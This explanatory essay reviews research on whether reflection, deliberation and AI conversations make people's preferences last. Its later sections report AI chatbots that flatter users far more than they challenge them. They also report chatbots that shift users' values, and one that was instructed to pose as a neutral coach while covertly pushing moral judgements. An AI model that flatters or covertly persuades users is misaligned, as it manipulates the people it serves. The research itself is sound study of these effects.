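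A fall of this size suggests that many of the quick answers were not well considered. People may have forgotten what else they needed to buy, or wanted to please the interviewer. Cook and colleagues list both among seven possible explanations, some of them less reassuring, such as neighbours working out together how best to answer. In Kolkata, 86% of those who had the night to think were very certain of their answer about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of the others, but there was no such difference for typhoid. Discussion may even reduce certainty. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people met in groups, a week apart. More than a third changed their answers during the week, and they ended up less certain than people interviewed alone.

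These vaccine surveys can't show whether the overnight answers would have lasted, because nobody asked again later. The quick answers might well have lasted too. Cook and colleagues also review studies that repeated such surveys two weeks to several years later, and nearly all found similar valuations both times. Many of these were postal surveys, in which people could take as long as they liked. But in one face-to-face study in Bangladesh, about reducing flood risk, 80% of people said six months later that they would answer the same way. An inflated answer from a hurried interview could therefore pass a retest, even though an evening's thought might have lowered it by a third.

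*Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* (Veldwijk, Viberg Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a Swedish study, asked adults in their fifties and sixties when they would want to hear about disease risks that a genetic test had found by accident. It randomly assigned some of them to wait seven days before choosing. Those who waited chose more consistently but felt no more certain, and both groups rated their certainty at 5.5 out of 7 on average. About a third of those who answered at once seemed keener to hear about a disease if it was unlikely and if nothing could prevent it. This odd pattern didn't appear among those who had waited, so it may have come from misreading the questions.

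However, a quarter of the people who completed the first part of the waiting version never came back for the second, so some of the extra consistency may reflect who stayed in the study rather than the week of thinking.

### Changes that wear off

The best evidence on how long such changes last is less encouraging. Simon and colleagues asked 28 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as a long commute or a private office, on a scale from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two offers, one with better pay and more holiday and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later. Right after choosing, their ratings had shifted to support their choice. For example, someone who had taken the better-paid job now minded working in a cubicle less. A second experiment, with 82 students, used two pairs of jobs and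 repeated the ratings after only 10 to 15 minutes.

The scores below measure how much the ratings favoured the job students chose. The last column gives *retention*, the share of an immediate change that remains at follow-up.

| Choice | Before | Just after | Later | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, after a week | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 | none |
| Second experiment, first pair, within 15 minutes | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 90% |
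| Second experiment, second pair, after 10 minutes | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 | 24% |

Simon and colleagues emphasize that the ratings had returned to roughly their old level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. The exception was the largest group, the 63% of students who took the better-paid job in the first pair, and they account for most of the 90%. The evidence that the shift fades within minutes is therefore weaker than it sounds. Only 28 people provide the evidence that it fades within a week. The rating questions also named the employer only just after the choice, which may have exaggerated both the shift and its disappearance.

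Even if the extra support for the choice did fade, the students might still have picked the same job a week later, with less enthusiasm. Their ratings had leaned towards that job before they saw the offers, and nobody asked them to choose again. They also had no reason to keep thinking about the decision, because the researchers had told them that both companies had moved out of state. Simon and colleagues expect such shifts to last longer when people keep going back over a decision, which might help explain why the holiday ratings in Sharot's experiment stayed higher for years.

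Writing down reasons can have a similarly temporary effect. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the rankings of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. This doesn't prove that the second group judged badly, since trained tasters aren't authorities on which jam a student enjoys.

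In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) judged students' choices by the students' own later opinion. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who first wrote down their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over an art print. A few weeks later, the students who had listed reasons were less happy with their posters than those who hadn't.

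Wilson's explanation is that people often can't observe why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give whatever comes to mind and is easy to put into words, then adjust their attitude to fit. For example, it is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. The new attitude later wears off and the old feeling returns, but by then they have already chosen the funny poster. *A Model of Dual Attitudes* (Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler, 2000) develops this into a theory in which a new attitude can override an old one without erasing it.

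This seems to conflict with the experiment on secretly altered political answers, where giving arguments made the false opinion last better. The results may differ because people see a poster every day, which can revive their original taste. Someone who has talked herself into a view on taxes rarely encounters anything within a week that would bring the old view back. Her stated reasons don't show that she has found out what she thinks in either case.

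A much larger experiment followed people for over a year. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefing materials that advisers with different views had checked for balance, talked in small groups with a moderator, and questioned experts. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a control group of 844 who stayed at home.

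Many participants changed their minds over the weekend. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the average score on immigration dropped from 4.34 to 3.17. Ten months later it was back to 4.01, so less than 30% of the change remained. About 16% remained for foreign policy and about 15% for the economy, where people had moved to the right. Nearly all of the change on health care remained, but that change was small. The control group's views had also moved over those months, and after allowing for this, Fishkin and colleagues found no clear lasting effect on policy views.

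They think this matters little for the exercise's purpose, because a government should take the public's recommendation to be what people think when the arguments are fresh. They consider it natural for opinions to drift back as memories fade and people return to their usual news and friends. On this view, the voters' best considered opinions were the ones they held on Sunday afternoon in Dallas, and those opinions didn't last. If researchers had surveyed them only before the weekend and ten months later, average opinion would have looked very steady.

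One could also argue that the Sunday opinions were the less authentic ones. The participants had spent three days getting to know people they disagreed with, and may have softened their views partly out of politeness. The averages don't show which opinions were more authentic, or how many individuals kept their new views.

Differences in voting intentions and political engagement did last, though changes in opinions about policy mostly didn't. A year later, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening" and argue that it explains the difference in voting. The two groups were similar in demographics and party, but people willing to give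 up a weekend to discuss politics may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't measure. If the effect is real, thinking can leave a person more engaged and change how she votes, even if her opinions about particular policies return to roughly what they were.

### When careful thought does last

Research on persuasion gives the strongest support for the idea that thinking makes an attitude last. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two ways a message can change someone's mind. On the *central route*, they think about the arguments. On the *peripheral route*, they rely on something simpler, such as whether the speaker is famous or seems to be an expert. *Central and Peripheral Routes* predicts that changes made by the central route will last relatively well and predict what people do.

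Petty, Haugtvedt and Smith (1995) gathered the evidence that reflection makes preferences last in *Elaboration as a Determinant of Attitude Strength*. Haugtvedt and Petty reported two of the better-known experiments in *Personality and Persuasion* (1992). In one, people watched an advertisement for a telephone answering machine. Straight afterwards, those who generally enjoy thinking liked the machine about as much as the others did, but two days later they had kept more of their favourable attitude. In the other, people read a message claiming that a food additive was unsafe, then one arguing the opposite. Those who enjoy thinking were harder to talk out of their new belief.

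People who enjoy thinking may also differ from others in memory or education, so these experiments don't prove that thinking made their opinions last. Shelly Chaiken avoided this problem in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) by randomly giving some students a reason to think. She told them they would discuss the topic of a message at a later session, while the other students expected to discuss something else. Opinions changed by the message lasted better among the students who expected to discuss its topic.

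The usual explanation is that a person who thinks about an argument connects it to other things she knows and goes over it more than once. She can later rebuild her opinion even if she has forgotten the message. Someone who was only impressed by the speaker has nothing to rebuild her opinion from once she forgets who the speaker was.

These experiments are evidence that considered preferences last longer than those picked up from a superficial cue, but the follow-ups came within days. The voters in Dallas had also thought hard, and then went home to an election campaign in which both parties argued for months against any compromise. Careful thought probably makes an opinion fade more slowly, but doesn't make it permanent.

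### Thinking about one side

The people who thought most about the answering-machine advertisement kept its conclusion longest, but they had weighed only the reasons the advertiser chose to give them and had heard nothing about rival machines. If someone had shown them a better machine at the same price, they might have changed their minds, in which case their original preference was never well considered.

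Resistance to a second message is also ambiguous, because a consolidated belief and an entrenched one might score the same on a test of resistance. A person's belief has been consolidated if she understands why an additive is dangerous and rightly keeps her belief because she can see that the rebuttal is weak. It is entrenched if she rejects a good rebuttal because she can produce clever objections to anything.

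It is also hard to tell how much someone has thought. In *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, Lindenberger (2025) distinguishes objective measures of how much people think from subjective measures of how much they believe they have thought. That belief alone can make people certain. In *The Mere Perception of Elaboration Creates Attitude Certainty* (2008), Barden and Petty found that people who believed they had thought more about something were surer of their attitude towards it. This fits the result for the students who started with easy choices between noises and became confident without becoming more consistent.

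People's views can also become one-sided without advertising. Abraham Tesser's *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978) reviews experiments in which people thought about something for a short time without new information. Their attitudes tended to become more extreme. For example, when people had a good impression of someone, a few minutes of thought left them with a better impression than people who had been distracted, and thinking made bad impressions worse. Tesser argues that people's existing views guide what comes to mind, so they remember facts that support those views and reinterpret facts that don't. He also found that the effect was weaker when people had the object in front of them, presumably because they could see when their thoughts had departed from it.

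Thinking of this kind can make a preference look much more stable. Suppose the woman in the bus survey picks the bus 75% of the time. In the model of choice used earlier, that is a lead of about 1.1, and she would give the same answer twice 62.5% of the time. She then spends an evening going over what she likes about buses. She learns nothing new and weighs no reason she hadn't already counted, but her lead doubles to 2.2. She now picks the bus 90% of the time and gives the same answer twice 82% of the time.

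## What does reflecting with an AI do to people's preferences?

The woman who spent an evening going over what she likes about buses had nobody to ask her about the parks. A conversational AI could ask. It could also notice that she had skipped the cost, or bring up something she said the day before, which a printed list of questions can't do. Many reflection aids are meant to help in this way, unlike assistants whose designers instruct them to persuade.

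Any benefit of reflecting with an AI has to be compared with the benefit of writing about the same questions, because writing also makes people think and costs almost nothing.

### Planning a career with an agent

Serena Soh and colleagues made this comparison in a trial of career planning. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports the trial's main results and analyses its transcripts. Young adults worked through four activities on four days. They chose the career goal that best fitted their interests, values and skills, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, turned the strategy into three steps with dates, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. They were randomly assigned either to talk to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or to answer nearly identical questions in a survey form. The trial ran first with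 165 students and then with 277 people recruited online to match the American census, of whom 224 finished. In the larger study, the two groups wrote almost the same amount, a little over 1,400 words each.

The programme helped people in both formats, according to daily surveys. But in the larger study, people who had talked to the agent ended up less settled than people who had only written.

| Measure | Agent compared with written questions (β) |
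| --- | --- |
| *Just after the programme* | |
| Exploration in depth | −0.08 |
| Identification with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Commitment to a career | −0.07 |
| Commitment making in general | −0.05 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| *One month later* | |
| Exploring careers broadly | +0.13 |

These effects are small. Depending on how the researchers coded the two groups, a β of 0.08 means a gap of either 0.08 or about 0.16 standard deviations. Even if the gap is 0.16, a randomly chosen agent user would score below a randomly chosen writer only about 54.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference in broad exploration after a month is larger, but under the same coding assumption the equivalent figure is only about 57%. The differences were not significant among the students in the first study, and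 career doubt was an exploratory outcome that the researchers had not preregistered.

### What the agent did

Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conversations. They had language models label all 17,930 turns from the two studies, after checking the labels against those of two human coders. In the larger study, the designers had told the agent not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns, though many of these were brief openers such as "Great". It raised a doubt that the person hadn't raised in only 1.2% of turns, and 55% of participants never received such a challenge during the four days. In the first study, where the instructions didn't mention challenges, the rate was 1.1%. The human coders often disagreed about which turns were challenges, but both found hardly any.

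This agent rarely gave people reasons against their own position, which are what a person thinking alone is most likely to miss. After people took a position, the agent was 42 times more likely to affirm them than to challenge them. When the researchers asked participants how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two-thirds of the answers described no change. One person wrote that "it's just reaffirmed things I already knew."

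The praise doesn't seem to explain why agent users ended up less settled. The agent praised some people in a quarter of its turns and others in three-quarters, and those who heard more praise ended up no less settled once the researchers accounted for their initial doubt.

Repeated demands for a decision are a better candidate. The form had one prompt to settle on a goal or a step, and it accepted any answer. The agent asked for a decision like this about ten times per person, and 45% of these requests came with some praise or approval. People answered 1,145 of the requests, and 15% of the answers weren't decisions. In one exchange, the agent asked whether someone should seek advice or apply widely for jobs. The person wanted to do both, so the agent asked which they would try first, and they guessed they would ask for advice, perhaps the following week. When the agent asked again like this,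 just over half the exchanges ended in a commitment. On a five-point scale of how certain people sounded, these commitments averaged 3.8, compared with about 4.3 for other decisions.

People who received more demands also reported more doubt about their career plans afterwards (β = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36), adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender. But this is an observational result from 107 people, and the only one of 32 such tests to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. The agent asked again because people hesitated, so an undecided person would have received more demands and might have ended up doubtful anyway. The association was about half as strong without the planning day, and the number of demands did not predict anything a month later. In the first study, the association was in the same direction but could easily have been chance.

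Nepal and colleagues found that none of the behaviours they counted predicted the drop in commitment. They suggest the cause may be something common to every conversation with the agent, such as having to answer to someone. Soh and colleagues had proposed that people feel more ownership of conclusions they reach by writing alone. Nepal and colleagues also had so few participants that their analysis could have missed a real effect of something the agent did more with some people than with others.

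People sounded more certain at the end of a typical session than at the beginning. Their average rating rose from 4.1 to 4.3, and they hedged about as much in their closing reflections as the people who only wrote. A designer who judged the agent by how its conversations ended would probably have thought it was helping people settle their preferences.

### Failed to settle, or kept from settling too soon?

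One interpretation of the trial is that the agent made it harder for people to settle on a career. The programme was meant to help them choose a direction and commit to it, and those who used the agent did slightly less of both. They also scored lower on exploration in depth, which is roughly how closely people examine a choice they have already made, and that is hard to see as a sign of better thinking. The people who received the most demands had more doubts but listed no more possible careers than anyone else.

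On the other interpretation, the agent kept some people from settling too early. Psychologists who study identity call commitment without much exploration *foreclosure*, as when someone becomes a lawyer because her parents always assumed she would. Participants in the larger study were 25 on average. If some of those who only wrote committed to the first plausible career they wrote down, the agent's users may have been right to hold back, and their greater flexibility and broader exploration a month later would be good signs.

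Whether more exploration is good depends on the kind of exploration. *Effects of a future work self writing intervention on ruminative career exploration* (2026) reports a trial of career writing without an AI among final-year students. It distinguishes reflective exploration from ruminative exploration, in which people go over the same worries without getting anywhere. Four writing sessions reduced rumination and some difficulties with deciding, but did not detectably increase reflective exploration. A participant in Soh's trial who was still looking at a range of careers after a month could have been exploring in either way.

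The trial's figures also measure how committed people felt, whereas a retest would show whether they made the same choice again. Suppose two people choose nursing on the first day. One rates her commitment at 4 out of 5, then a month later chooses law and again rates her commitment at 4. The other chooses nursing both times and rates her commitment at 2 both times. The second has the more stable preference, although the first felt more committed on both dates. The outcome questionnaires measured how settled people's identities and plans were, so they can't show whether the agent's users would have changed careers more often. More frequent changes would fit either interpretation anyway.

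### A temporary change in values

An AI assistant can affect what seems important to its users even if it doesn't press them to decide. Its *lean* is the direction in which it tends to move them, intended or not. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) looked for a lean in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or settle the question, and they named no values in the instructions.

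The 200 American participants each gave written advice on three dilemmas taken from real posts online. In one, a person could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants rated how similar they were to people with various values, using a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers compared how highly each participant rated personal values, such as success and independence, with social ones, such as security and caring for others.

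Nobody used an AI for the first or third dilemma. Before writing their advice on the second, 150 people discussed it with one of the three models for up to about ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed passage of about 350 words that set out the considerations already in the post. The three models also wrote this passage, so both groups saw text written by AI.

After the conversations, people's priorities had moved towards the personal side by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the control group's, on a six-point scale. In standard deviations, the effects ranged from 0.37 for Gemini to 0.51 for ChatGPT. Most of the change came from higher ratings for success and influence over others. People didn't report caring much less about others, but caring about others counted for less relative to their other values.

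By the questionnaire after the third dilemma, the difference between those who had talked to a model and the control group had almost disappeared. The third part of the session took only about six minutes, so the effect faded much faster than it did after the weekend in Dallas. But roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose scores were still rising. The average scores of those who had talked to a model had fallen, but were still some distance from where they began.

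The follow-up also used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items. That prevents people from repeating remembered answers, but it makes the fading harder to interpret. Thinking about the job offer with an AI might have made ambition seem important to that decision in particular. If the researchers had asked about the job offer again the next day, they might have found the same shift.

A temporary shift can have permanent results if someone makes a decision before it fades, as with the students who took home a funny poster after listing their reasons. A person who accepted the job right after the conversation would have to live with the move even if her priorities changed back later that day. Rahman and colleagues don't know whether this would happen, because they didn't score which option people recommended. They found that people's advice reused words and ideas from their own conversation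 more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

All three models moved people in a similar direction, possibly because the models share a leaning. Rahman and colleagues suspect that it comes from the Western, individualistic values that other researchers have found in the output of such models. However, the people who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, and had to put their thoughts into words. The extra time and effort might have moved them towards personal values even if the models had no leaning. It is also unclear whether the shift was a distortion. Someone who usually puts her family first might realize during the conversation that she had never properly considered her own ambitions, and then it would be a loss if the effect wore off.

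### A change that lasted two weeks

Another short conversation had a more durable effect. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to increase people's intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. Half of the 400 participants had a structured conversation of about twelve minutes with GPT-4.1. The model asked them to explain intellectual humility, apply it to examples, and then think of situations in which it would help. The other half talked with the model for a similar time about the American health system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

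Everyone rated themselves on six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong," before the conversation, just after it and two weeks later. On a seven-point scale, the humility group gained 0.19 points more than the control group, both immediately and at the follow-up. About 14.5% of the humility group improved by more than measurement error would easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the others.

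This assistant was instructed to promote humility, so it was not neutral. Participants heard from a friendly partner why humility was good, explained this themselves, and then rated how humble they were. Some may have learned which answers sounded better and still remembered this two weeks later. They could also have remembered their earlier ratings, because the same six statements appeared all three times, whereas the items in the study of values changed. To show that participants had become humbler, the researchers would have to see them change their minds when given good evidence.

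The study also shows why a falling retest correlation can be hard to interpret. In the control group, the correlation between scores before and after the conversation was 0.90. In the humility group it was 0.80, because some people changed a lot and others hardly at all. If the scale measures what it is supposed to, the group with less stable scores was the one that improved. Its members should also be more willing to change other opinions when they have reason to. An assistant that made people humbler might therefore make their preferences less stable for a good reason.

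### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

People might also stick to a goal because they expect someone to ask about it. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three goals for the coming month in one of three ways. One group talked to "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and a third just typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the researchers reminded people of their goals and asked how much progress they had made. The analysis included the 323 people who came back and passed the attention checks.

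Leon's users rated their progress at 3.45 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.34 for people who used the written questions and 3.02 for people who had no help. The difference between Leon and no help was statistically significant, at a third of a standard deviation. The difference between Leon and the written questions was 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

Leon asked its users follow-up questions and invited them to check in later, and they felt more accountable than people who answered the written questions, by 0.43 standard deviations. In a statistical model of why the two groups differed in progress, this feeling added 0.15 points, slightly more than the whole gap of 0.11. The researchers also tested whether Leon helped by leading people to goals that suited them better, measured by how far people pursued their goals out of interest or because the goals mattered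 to them, rather than out of guilt or outside pressure. Neither Leon nor the written questions did detectably better on this measure than leaving people alone, and it did not explain any of the difference in progress.

The model can't prove that accountability caused the progress, since people who readily feel accountable may also be more diligent. The comparison may also be biased against Leon. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the written questions, and 53 gave up. Those who finished were probably more patient than average, which would have improved the results for the written questions.

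If the effect came from accountability, a person might keep a goal for two weeks because she expected someone to check, without having thought any harder about whether she wanted it. A coach can still be useful in this way, since people often fail to do things they have good reason to want, but helping someone keep to a goal is different from helping her choose one.

Some evidence suggests that Leon also helped with the choice. Although the task was about careers, 40% of the goals its users set were about something else, compared with 11% for the written questions and 13% with no help. The designers had told Leon to follow users' lead if they said other things mattered more. Users with at least one such goal reported that their goals fit their own motives better than users who set only career goals did. This was an exploratory comparison between people who had chosen different goals, so the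 first group may already have known better what they wanted.

### How much does the AI add to writing?

Other studies also leave it unclear how much people gain from the AI itself when the task already makes them think. Jeon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, tested letters and chats from an AI playing the participant's future self. In their week-long study of 36 young adults, the overall benefits for career exploration were about the same as when people wrote both sides of the correspondence themselves, though the group was too small to rule out a useful difference. In the experiment described in *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* (2026), people who made an AI-generated image of themselves had a clearer idea of who they were than people who did an unrelated task. They still did at a follow-up, but by then they had no reliable advantage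 over people who had only written a description of themselves.

An AI may help more when people don't know enough to think the question through alone. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website for planning medical care at the end of life, with AI assistants that ask about a person's values, answer medical questions and go through the consequences of each choice. Twelve people tried it with and without the assistants. With the assistants, they learned more, explored their values more and felt more confident in their decisions, and 11 of the 12 preferred that version.

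Confidence is weak evidence here, as it was for the students who became sure of their taste in noises after a few easy choices. The consultations that Hsu and colleagues studied while designing their tool offer a better reason to want one. A social worker in Taiwan described a patient who said nothing during the session and then asked for every available treatment. The patient's relatives were shocked and kept asking questions afterwards. The patient turned out to want to die with dignity, and the form had to be signed again.

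### The missing retest

A limited search of recent research papers found no trial from 2026 that tested whether reflecting with an AI makes preferences more stable, although one may exist. Such a trial would need to give people a set of choices, let some of them think the choices over with an assistant, and present the same choices again weeks later. Keswani and colleagues repeated the same kidney choices, but without an AI to help people think. The studies with an AI followed people for up to a month but measured other things.

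Soh's trial had participants pick a career goal on the first day of the programme, which provided half of the data needed for a retest. If the follow-up a month later had asked everyone to pick again, the researchers could have compared retest agreement between participants who talked to the agent and those who only wrote.

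## How long do preferences last when an AI has moved them?

Researchers have retested people more often after an AI tried to persuade them than after it helped them reflect. Experiments that randomly assign people to talk to an AI that tries to persuade them show how long a view can last when an AI supplied it, which is relevant to how often unconsidered preferences survive a retest.

### Political opinions after one month and after ten

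*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

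A month later, the researchers recontacted people from the first of their three experiments. In the round of conversations on ten issues, 36% of the immediate effect had lasted, and in the round on a much wider range of issues, 42% had. These figures come only from people who had talked to GPT-4o and gave ratings both times, so they cover far fewer than 76,977 people. They don't show whether opinions changed by the other models lasted as well.

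Experiments on elections produced a similar figure. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conversations favouring one candidate raised support for that candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this remained a month later. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that a chatbot reduced polarisation among Americans over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that effects persisted for a month. These changes all outlasted the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues observed, which had nearly disappeared by the end of the same session.

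*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with an AI or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026, 2,782 of the roughly 4,050 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. For most of them, the gap was about ten months.

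| Persuader | Effect just after, in points | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% confidence interval) | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

At follow-up, the AI's effect was still detectable and the human persuaders' was not, but the figures are too imprecise to show that opinions last longer when they come from an AI. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the share that remained could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for the AI and anything up to 26% for the human persuaders. The AI's effect was also larger to begin with, so more of it would have been left to detect even if both had faded at the same rate. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share. They had not preregistered the follow-up, though people came back at similar rates from the AI and human groups, and the AI's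 advantage remained in their checks for dropout.

The 2025 and 2026 studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that these opinions fade mostly in the first month or so, and that whatever survives fades slowly. If the rate were constant, with 60% of what was left disappearing every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far below 14%.

One possible reason is that a few people keep nearly all of the change while the rest return to their old view. The averages can't confirm this, because a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their change or that one person in seven kept all of it. In the second case, an AI would have given a minority a new opinion that they still held most of a year later.

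The effects on behaviour also faded. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

An AI may also have much less influence outside paid experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, in which an assistant was set up to argue an assigned side on universal basic income with some of its users. Over eight weeks, only 44% of those users had such a conversation, and the average was 1.2 conversations per person. Their views changed too little for anyone to measure how long the change lasted.

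### Reflection and role-play about refugees

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation. In one, which was close to a reflection aid, the AI interviewed people about their own reasons and values. In another, it took them through a role-play as a displaced person. The control group talked to a chatbot about daily life. The experiment with a follow-up began with 554 people in Britain, and 521 took part again two weeks later.

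Immediately after the role-play, people who had taken part scored 7.7 points higher than the control group on a 100-point scale of support for refugees. After two weeks the gap was 5.9 points, or 77% of the original, but that percentage is unreliable because the confidence interval for the later gap runs from −0.2 to 12.1. On support for refugee policies, the gap was 7.6 points at first and 9.6 later, and neither figure was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

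Two weeks after the interview, people's support for refugees was only 1.0 point higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. We would expect an average effect near zero if the interview had helped people reach their own conclusions, with some becoming more supportive and others less, but also if it had done nothing. In two earlier experiments, in Britain and Kenya, the same kind of interview raised support by 2.9 and 5.5 points immediately afterwards, so it may have been slightly biased towards the researchers' cause.

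### Moral judgements moved in both directions

All the conversations about refugees aimed to increase support. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a chatbot tried to raise some of people's moral judgements and lower others. The researchers asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the acts and discussed something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs, for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

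| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

According to the paper's summary, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved a little further in the chatbot's direction, but neither additional shift was statistically significant.

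A bigger problem is how the study chose which way the chatbot would argue. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction only if it was exactly 5. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one next time, and people who give an unusually low one tend to give a higher one, whether or not anyone has talked to them. This regression to the mean moved ratings in the same direction as the chatbot. It would hardly show after five minutes, when people can remember their last rating, but it should show after two weeks.

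For comparison, Teng and colleagues looked at acts that people had rated above 5 and then not discussed. Those ratings fell over the two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the chatbot's effect lasted. But the gap between the two groups of ratings must have narrowed. The lowered ratings persisted, but the chatbot probably accounted for less of the drop at the end of the two weeks than at the beginning.

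Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Two weeks later, the chatbot had no clear overall effect on these ratings. Someone could apparently come to think worse of the manager without thinking the manager deserved more punishment.

The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and required it to hide which way it was pushing. Its stated aim was to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective". To raise a rating, it brought up harm, duties and irreversible consequences; to lower one, it brought up good motives, pressure on the person and the chance to put things right. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot. A user would have had trouble telling it apart from a real reflection aid.

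### Coming to prefer an AI as a confidant

An AI can also change how much people want to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI for talking about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

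| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Day 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The people who stuck to non-personal topics had the same daily sessions with ChatGPT, but their preferences hardly changed, so getting used to the software can't explain the shift. However, the groups already differed by up to 11 points on day 1, more than random assignment usually produces in groups of this size. The researchers adjusted for each person's first answer.

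The researchers asked the second set of questions on day 28, at the end of a month of daily use, and did not ask again. The trial shows that a preference grew while people kept using the system, but not whether it lasts after they stop. If people keep confiding in an AI because they already do, and lose the habit of confiding in friends, that would be lock-in, but the trial doesn't show whether anyone confided in friends less.

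Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments, with 944 people in the main analysis. Participants said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference was in the same direction among people who had originally asked for a human, so talking to the AI could affect people's next choice even when they hadn't asked for it.

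However, about 68% of the people who talked to the AI had already wanted an AI, so the overall share barely rose. Among those who talked to a human, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who met a human stranger and became more willing to talk to one again. This before-and-after comparison is rough because the question changed slightly and the study had no group that went without a conversation.

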